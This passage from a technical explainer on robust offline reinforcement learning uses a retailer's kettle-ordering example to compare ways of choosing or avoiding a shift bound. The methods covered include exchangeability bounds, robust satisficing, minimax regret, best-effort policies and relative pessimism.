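The user must still choose two other settings. The first, β, controls how far the learner lowers a source row's value towards the worst prediction. At 0 the learner ignores the predictions, and at 1 it uses the worst one. In tests where the source robots had restricted joints, the best β was 0.1 for a hopping robot and 1.0 for a walking one. The second setting is a threshold, the error size above which a Huber loss reduces a row's influence. Its best value also varied from task to task. Qiao and colleagues suggest starting with a β of at most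 1 and a threshold of 30 or 50. To tune the settings further, the user needs some way to compare policies in the target environment.

With those settings, DROCO scored a total of 1,105 across 16 tasks with restricted joints, compared with 970 for the next best method. DARA's total was 923, about the same as the 925 for IQL trained on both logs without any correction. DROCO also lost less of its score than two rival methods when the target environment changed further, but this doesn't show how large a change it would withstand elsewhere.

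### Nineteen earlier products

A retailer that can't run a trial may still have records of earlier launches. Suppose it has measured exactly how far each of n earlier products was from the old kettle. Suppose also that the earlier products and the new one are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information and any other order would have been equally likely. The largest past distance is then a bound with a known chance of failure:

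1. The retailer fixed the old kettle as the reference before looking at the other products. Each product's distance depends only on that product, so the n + 1 distances are exchangeable too.
2. Each of them therefore has the same chance of being the largest.
3. The new product exceeds all the earlier ones only if its distance is the single largest. The probability of this is at most 1/(n + 1), and it is lower if ties can occur.

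The chance of failure is at most 5% with 19 earlier products, but it can be as high as 25% with three. Recording more weeks of sales for each product does not lower these limits, because each product counts only once. A retailer with 39 earlier products could use the second-largest distance and still have at most a 5% chance of failure.

The argument needs no assumption about how the sizes of shifts are distributed, but the 5% is an average over the histories the retailer might have had. If its 19 products were unusually similar to the old kettle, the next one has a more than 5% chance of exceeding the bound. When the products are independent draws from a continuous distribution, about 14% of retailers with 19 products will have a bound that fails more than 10% of the time.

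The argument fails when there is a trend. If every new product sells a little faster than the one before, the newest is always the farthest from the old kettle, and the bound fails every time. An adversary can also break the bound, for example a competitor who learns it and cuts prices far enough to exceed it. The retailer may break it too, by launching something unusual or by keeping records only of products that sold well.

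Measurement error is easier to deal with. The retailer can compute an upper confidence limit for each past distance and use the largest. Only the limit for the product that was truly farthest has to hold, so if each limit fails 2.5% of the time, the total chance of failure with 19 products is at most 7.5%. But each limit must cover every state-action pair. If no manager ever ordered forty units of any product, none of the 19 distances accounts for that order.

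### A hundred and one cities

The last of the three papers that Cheung and Lyu mention, *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (Si and colleagues, 2020), compares several environments in practice. It uses records of 180,002 voters in 101 Michigan cities. Each voter had received nothing or one of four letters encouraging them to vote. The reward was 1 if the person voted and 0 otherwise, minus an assumed cost for the chosen action. The aim was to learn from some cities which letter, if any, to send each person, then use that policy in other cities.

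To choose a radius, Si and colleagues randomly set aside a fifth of the training cities and estimated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between those cities and the rest. This estimate adds up differences in voters' characteristics and differences in how similar voters responded. They repeated the split 100 times, and about 90% of the estimates were below 0.2.

This procedure estimates environment shift, but 0.2 isn't a 90% bound for a new city. The 100 splits reuse the same cities, so they don't count as 100 separate environments in the rank argument. Each split also compares a pooled group of about twenty cities with the others. The group's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the rest is at most the average of its cities' divergences, so a single city could easily differ by more than 0.2.

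They then tested policies on each of the 101 cities, training on the other 100 each time. The table below shows the 5th percentile of the cities' average rewards, which indicates how a policy does in unfavourable places.

| Radius | 5th percentile of reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.110 |
| 0.1 | −0.101 |
| 0.2 | −0.079 |
| 0.3 | −0.068 |
| 0.4 | −0.068 |

A radius of 0.3 gave slightly more protection than 0.2, as one might expect if single cities differ more than groups do. The evidence is weak, though, because some of the variation is sampling noise. An average city has only about 1,800 voters, and about a ninth of them received any particular letter. At 0.4, the example policy shown sends nothing to most voters, because sending nothing has the least variable reward.

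Si and colleagues present the estimate of 0.2 as a guide and regard the choice of radius as more managerial than scientific. In their view, it depends on how much risk decision-makers will accept and how different they expect the new place to be.

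## Can a robust policy be built without stating a size at all?

Several methods let the user supply something other than a shift bound, such as a profit target or a rule for weighing one possible loss against another. For example, a retailer who can't say how different the new kettle will be may still know how much profit the shop needs to pay its rent. These methods give the learner a different goal, so their guarantees differ too.

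### Naming a target

Herbert Simon coined "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough rather than the best. In robust satisficing, the user states a target value τ, and the learner looks for the policy that best maintains that value as the environment moves away from the nominal model. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2025) studies two versions of this approach. The adversary in that paper disturbs the learner's action rather than the environment, but the formulas carry over to transition models.

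One version looks for the policy that meets the target under the largest shift. For each policy π, let

ρ(π) = the largest ρ such that (value of π under P) ≥ τ for every model P within ρ of the nominal model

The learner picks the policy with the largest ρ(π). The other version accepts a shortfall but wants it to grow slowly with the shift. Let

k(π) = the smallest k ≥ 0 such that (value of π under P) ≥ τ − k · (distance from P to the nominal model) for every model P

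Here the learner picks the policy with the smallest k(π). Both versions rule out any policy that misses the target under the nominal model.

In the earlier example, the safe action is worth 0.5 and the risky action is worth 0.8 minus the shift, where the shift can be anything from 0 to 0.8.

| Target τ | Shift that the safe action tolerates | Shift that the risky action tolerates | k, safe | k, risky | Choice |
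|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Misses the target | 0.1 | None | 0.875 | Risky |
| 0.6 | Misses the target | 0.2 | None | 0.75 | Risky |
| 0.4 | Any | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | Safe |

The two versions agree here, but they can differ when an action fails suddenly. Suppose a third action gives a reward of 0.8 up to a shift of 0.3 and nothing beyond it. It meets the target of 0.6 under larger shifts than the risky action does, so the first version picks it. The third action's k is 2, because its reward falls 0.6 short of the target just past a shift of 0.3, so the second version still picks the risky action. At a shift of 0.4, the third action earns nothing and the risky one earns 0.4.

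### What a target leaves open

Choosing a target is an indirect way of choosing a radius. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) credits Jaillet and colleagues with showing that classical robust problems can be rewritten as a search for the largest uncertainty set under which a target can still be met. In the example, the retailer could raise the radius from zero until the best worst case fell to 0.6, which happens at a radius of 0.2. The best robust action at that radius is the risky one.

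The learner can compute that 0.2 from the log, but it measures how much shift the policy can tolerate, not how much the new kettle has changed. A poorly chosen target can therefore lead to too little or too much caution, just as a poorly chosen radius can. A target of 0.6 leads to the risky action even if the actual shift is 0.4, and a target of 0.4 leads to the safe action even if nothing has changed.

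A retailer who cares only about reaching the target can choose without knowing the size of the shift. If the shop closes whenever it earns less than 0.6, it always closes under the safe action but stays open under the risky one if the shift is at most 0.2. The risky action is therefore the right choice whatever the shift turns out to be. If the shop needs only 0.5, the safe action is the right choice because it reaches that target under every shift.

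This works because the shifts in the example differ only in size, but shifts can also differ in direction. A new kettle can sell faster or slower than the old one, and one ordering rule might meet the target only if sales rise while another meets it only if sales fall. The rule that tolerates the larger shift in every direction can still fail where the other would have succeeded. A target can be guaranteed unconditionally only if some policy meets it in every possible environment, and such a target is usually very low.

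### Targets in problems with many states

*Robust Satisficing MDPs* (Ruan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) extends the second version to Markov decision processes. The learner chooses a plan u, where u(s, a) is the expected number of times it will take action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The plan's value, the sum of r(s, a) · u(s, a), must reach τ.

A plan must also be possible. The retailer can't find an empty shelf more often than the shop starts with one or arrives at one. A plan that balances for the old kettle may not balance for the new one, so Ruan and colleagues allow an imbalance that grows with the distance between the two. The learner minimises the sum of the numbers kₛ ≥ 0, subject to the target and to the following condition for every state s and every transition model P:

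(planned visits to s) − (starts in s + discounted arrivals in s under P) ≤ kₛ · (distance from P to the nominal model)

This condition limits the imbalance rather than the lost reward, but a limit on the reward follows. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each unit of imbalance can account for at most 1/(1 − γ) of the plan's value. The policy's value under P is therefore at least

τ − (distance from P to the nominal model) · Σ kₛ / (1 − γ)

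The retailer can compute everything in this expression except the distance. The expression is a certificate for all shifts at once, but the retailer can't use it to work out how much the new kettle will earn.

Ruan and colleagues show that the target can't exceed the value of the best ordinary policy under the nominal model. A target equal to that value gives an ordinary optimal policy, so the useful targets lie below it. They argue that people find a target return easier to choose than a radius because the target return is in the same units as the goal.

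They tested the method on a standard problem about swimming up a river. They planned with the true transition model, then ran the policies in 1,000 altered models. The table compares the return each method predicted with the median return its policy earned, calculated from the median differences they report.

| Method | Predicted return | Median return earned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planning | 58.6 | 54.2 |
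| Target at 90% of the ordinary value | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| Target at 80% | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| Robust planning, radius 0.3 | 38.6 | 54.2 |
| Robust planning, radius 0.6 | 27.2 | 54.2 |

Robust planning's predictions were much too low, and those from robust satisficing were closer. But the policies earned nearly the same, so in this test setting a target improved the predictions and not the reward. The prediction at the 90% target was accurate because the alterations happened to reduce the value of ordinary planning by about 8%. A user would have needed some idea of that figure to choose 90% rather than 60%, where the prediction was 35.2 and the median return was 53.1.

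In another test, with policies learned from small samples, robust satisficing had higher average and low-percentile returns than the alternatives in most cases. Ruan and colleagues chose its target by cross-validation, which is suited to sampling error, but with only the old kettle's log it would choose a target that suits the old kettle.

### Learning by querying

Most recent theory of robust satisficing concerns learners that can run experiments, so its methods are not offline. In Saday and colleagues' problem, the learner repeatedly picks an input, such as a dose of medicine. An adversary changes it by an unknown amount, and the learner sees both the changed input and a noisy result. The best input can be impossible to learn, because a strong enough adversary could always move the learner's choice away from it.

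They therefore measure success against the target, τ. Lenient regret adds up the shortfalls below τ. Robust satisficing regret adds up only the shortfalls below τ − k·ε, where k is the smallest value available to any action and ε is the most the adversary could change the input that round. *Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2023) had earlier given an algorithm for changes in the surrounding conditions. Its robust satisficing regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, with a bound that doesn't depend on the size of the shift. Bounding its lenient regret requires assumptions about that size.

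The first result is consistent with the impossibility theorems because its benchmark falls as the shift grows. In the safe-or-risky example with a target of 0.6, k is 0.75, so at a shift of 0.4 the benchmark is 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. The risky action earns 0.4, so its robust satisficing regret is zero. Yet its lenient regret is 0.2 per round, and it earns 0.1 less than the safe action. A learner can therefore meet this standard at every shift without matching a learner that knows the shift.

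Kinnunen, Mikkola and colleagues (2026), in *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization*, study a problem closer to the retailer's, in which disturbances begin only after deployment. Their example is a cake recipe that professionals develop with accurate scales and ovens for people who have neither. The algorithm looks for the recipe that tolerates the largest error while still producing a good enough cake. It concentrates its experiments near the boundary between good and bad cakes, since that boundary determines how much error a recipe can tolerate. Users could apply Saday and colleagues' method to this problem by adding artificial disturbances during development, but they would have to assume a maximum disturbance.

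The professionals in the test kitchen can find out what happens if home ovens run ten degrees too hot by baking a cake ten degrees hotter, but the retailer can't make the old kettle sell like the new one.

### Minimising the largest regret

Another approach drops the target and returns to ordinary regret, measured against the best policy for the actual environment. The minimax regret rule picks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all the environments considered.

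In the safe-or-risky example, this rule takes the risk with probability 3/8. That limits the expected loss to 0.1875, the amount that no learner can avoid. A retailer with eight similar shops could take the risk in three of them instead of choosing at random.

This protection can reduce earnings. At a shift of 0.8, the mixed policy earns only 0.3125 on average, while playing safe would earn 0.5. The rule is therefore unsuitable for a retailer that needs 0.5 to survive.

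The rule also requires a range of shifts. If the largest shift considered is D, and D is at least 0.3, the best probability of taking the risk is 0.3/D. The following table compares this rule with one that maximises the worst case and one that maximises the average over equally likely shifts.

| Largest shift considered | Best worst case | Smallest maximum regret | Best average |
|---|---|---|---|
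| 0.2 | Risky | Risky | Risky |
| 0.4 | Safe | Risky with probability 0.75 | Risky |
| 0.8 | Safe | Risky with probability 0.375 | Safe |

All three answers depend on the range. Minimax regret has the advantage of still using the log when the range is trivial. Rewards in the example can't fall below zero, so 0.8 is a valid bound that requires no knowledge of the new environment. With that bound, a worst-case planner chooses the safe action however well the risky action did in the log. The minimax regret rule takes the risky action with probability 0.17 if that action averaged 0.6 in the log, 0.375 if it averaged 0.8, and 0.44 if it averaged 0.9.

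### Choosing the radius by simulation

One can also use statistical decision theory to choose the radius. Blesch and Eisenhauer, whose urn example appeared earlier, apply it to a well-known bus maintenance problem. Each month, a manager must either do basic maintenance on a bus, which costs more as its mileage rises, or replace the engine at a fixed cost. The manager has records of past mileage but doesn't know the true distribution of monthly mileage.

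The manager plans for the worst distribution in a Kullback–Leibler ball around the recorded one. A confidence level ω sets the radius, so that the ball contains the true distribution with probability of about ω. When mileage can rise by three possible amounts, as here, the formula reduces to

radius = −ln(1 − ω) / N

where N is the number of records. To find the best ω, Blesch and Eisenhauer proceed as follows:

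1. They take many possible distributions of monthly mileage, spread evenly over the whole range, and draw 100 samples of 55 records from each.
2. For each sample, they compute a policy at every confidence level on a grid from 0 to 1.
3. They simulate each policy under the distribution that produced its sample, and average the results for each distribution and confidence level.
4. They compare the confidence levels by their worst average, their largest regret and their overall average.

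| Criterion | Best confidence level | Radius with 55 records |
|---|---|---|
| Best worst case | 0.36 | 0.008 |
| Smallest maximum regret | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Best average, all distributions equally likely | 0 | 0 |

A conventional 95% level would give a radius of 0.054, several times larger than any of these. In a separate simulation based on the original bus records, the 95% policy did better than ordinary planning only when the true distribution was at least as bad as the worst one in the 50% ball.

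A manager who cares only about the worst case would still choose 0.36 rather than 1, because extra caution is useful only when the manager could draw the wrong conclusion from the records. A level of 1 means planning for the worst distribution imaginable, whatever the records show. But if that distribution were the true one, the records would reflect it, and an ordinary planner would respond correctly without the extra caution.

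In these simulations, each policy runs under the distribution that produced its records, so the chosen radius covers only sampling error. To cover an environment shift, the simulations would have to use pairs of environments, one for the records and one for the test, and someone would have to decide how far apart the two could be. That decision again sets a range of shifts, and the previous table shows that the choice of range can change the answer under every criterion.

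### Breaking ties between cautious policies

Two policies can have the same worst-case value even when one is clearly better. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two actions. The first leads to a rewarding state with probability ξ and the second with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case, ξ is 0 and neither action reaches the rewarding state, so a robust planner may choose either. But the second action is better for every other value of ξ.

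A policy is best-effort if no other policy does at least as well under every model in the uncertainty set and better under some. A policy that is both best-effort and optimal in the worst case provably exists if the set lets the model vary independently in each state. One algorithm for finding such a policy first finds all the policies with the best worst-case performance, then keeps those that do best under the most favourable model. If several remain, it compares how quickly their values change as the model moves away from each extreme.

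Their tests used a robot on a slippery grid. In every direction, the robot could choose between a move with a fixed chance of slipping and one whose chance of slipping could be lower but never higher. PRISM, a widely used planning program, tended to pick whichever move came first in the problem file. When the better move came second, PRISM's policy chose it in only about 22% of states. The extra step raised this to 100% and took less than twice the time.

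This can reduce the loss from choosing too large a radius. Suppose a supplier's refund keeps the risky action's reward from falling below 0.5. At any radius of 0.3 or more, both actions have a worst case of 0.5, so an ordinary robust planner may choose the safe action and lose up to 0.3. A best-effort planner chooses the risky action, which is the right choice at every shift.

Without the refund, best-effort planning changes nothing, because the safe action alone has the best worst case at any radius above 0.3. Even a refund that guaranteed 0.49 would not be enough, since the tie must be exact. Abate and colleagues leave near-ties to future work. Their method also still requires the user to supply an uncertainty set.

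### Postponing the choice

Xie and colleagues train one policy for many uncertainty sets. The policy takes the set as an input, along with the current state, and acts more or less cautiously depending on the set. A retailer using this method might not have to choose a set until the new kettle is on sale.

After deployment, several neural networks estimate the environment's properties from the robot's latest movements. A new set of possible values is centred on the average of their estimates and is wider when the estimates differ more. The policy therefore becomes less cautious about properties the robot can measure quickly, such as the strength of its motors, but stays cautious about the size of the peg.

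In the peg test, this method's worst result among 50 sampled environments averaged 83.4, compared with 70.6 for a policy that took the initial set as an input but didn't update it, and 43.2 for an ordinary robust policy trained for the whole range. When the initial set wrongly excluded the true environment, the method also did better than policies that didn't update. Such errors matter less when the robot can correct them through properties it can measure.

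This was an early attempt to avoid fixing a single set before training, but it isn't an offline method. Xie and colleagues train in simulators whose properties they know, and the robot needs an initial set when it starts. The user also chooses how cautious to be within a set, for example by training on the worst 25%, 50% or 75% of its environments. In the peg test, 50% worked best.

A retailer could also use the log to prepare a policy for each possible shift bound, but it would still have to specify the bound before using one.

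### Guaranteeing an improvement on the old policy

A retailer could also aim only to do better than its managers did, rather than to find the best policy. Adversarially trained actor-critic, an offline method from 2022, does this through relative pessimism. It scores each policy by its lowest plausible advantage over the behaviour policy, rather than by its lowest plausible value. The user sets a penalty strength, which controls how closely a value function must fit the log to count as plausible.

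The guarantee holds over a wide range of penalty strengths. The argument is short if we ignore sampling error and assume that the learner can represent both the behaviour policy and the true value functions:

1. The behaviour policy's advantage over itself is zero under every value function.
2. The learner picks the policy whose lowest plausible advantage is highest, so this advantage is at least zero.
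3. The true value function of that policy fits the log, so it is among the plausible ones at any penalty strength.
4. The policy's true advantage is therefore at least zero.

The penalty strength affects how much the policy improves on the managers' rule, but not whether it does at least as well. This method therefore avoids the careful tuning that other pessimistic methods require.

The third step fails after an environment shift. The log records how the old kettle sold, so a value function that is true for the new kettle may fit the log badly, and the learner may never consider that function.

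Suppose the managers chose the safe action 90% of the time and the risky one 10%. In the old environment, their rule earned 0.53 on average, and a learned policy that always takes the risky action earns 0.27 more. After a shift of d, that advantage becomes 0.27 − 0.9d. At a shift of 0.5, the learned policy earns 0.30, while the managers' rule would earn 0.48.

The new policy is still better in this example if the shift is below 0.3. More generally, if the shift can change any policy's value by at most x, a policy that is better than the managers' rule by m in the old environment is still better in the new one whenever m is greater than 2x. The retailer can estimate m from the log but needs a bound on the shift to calculate x.
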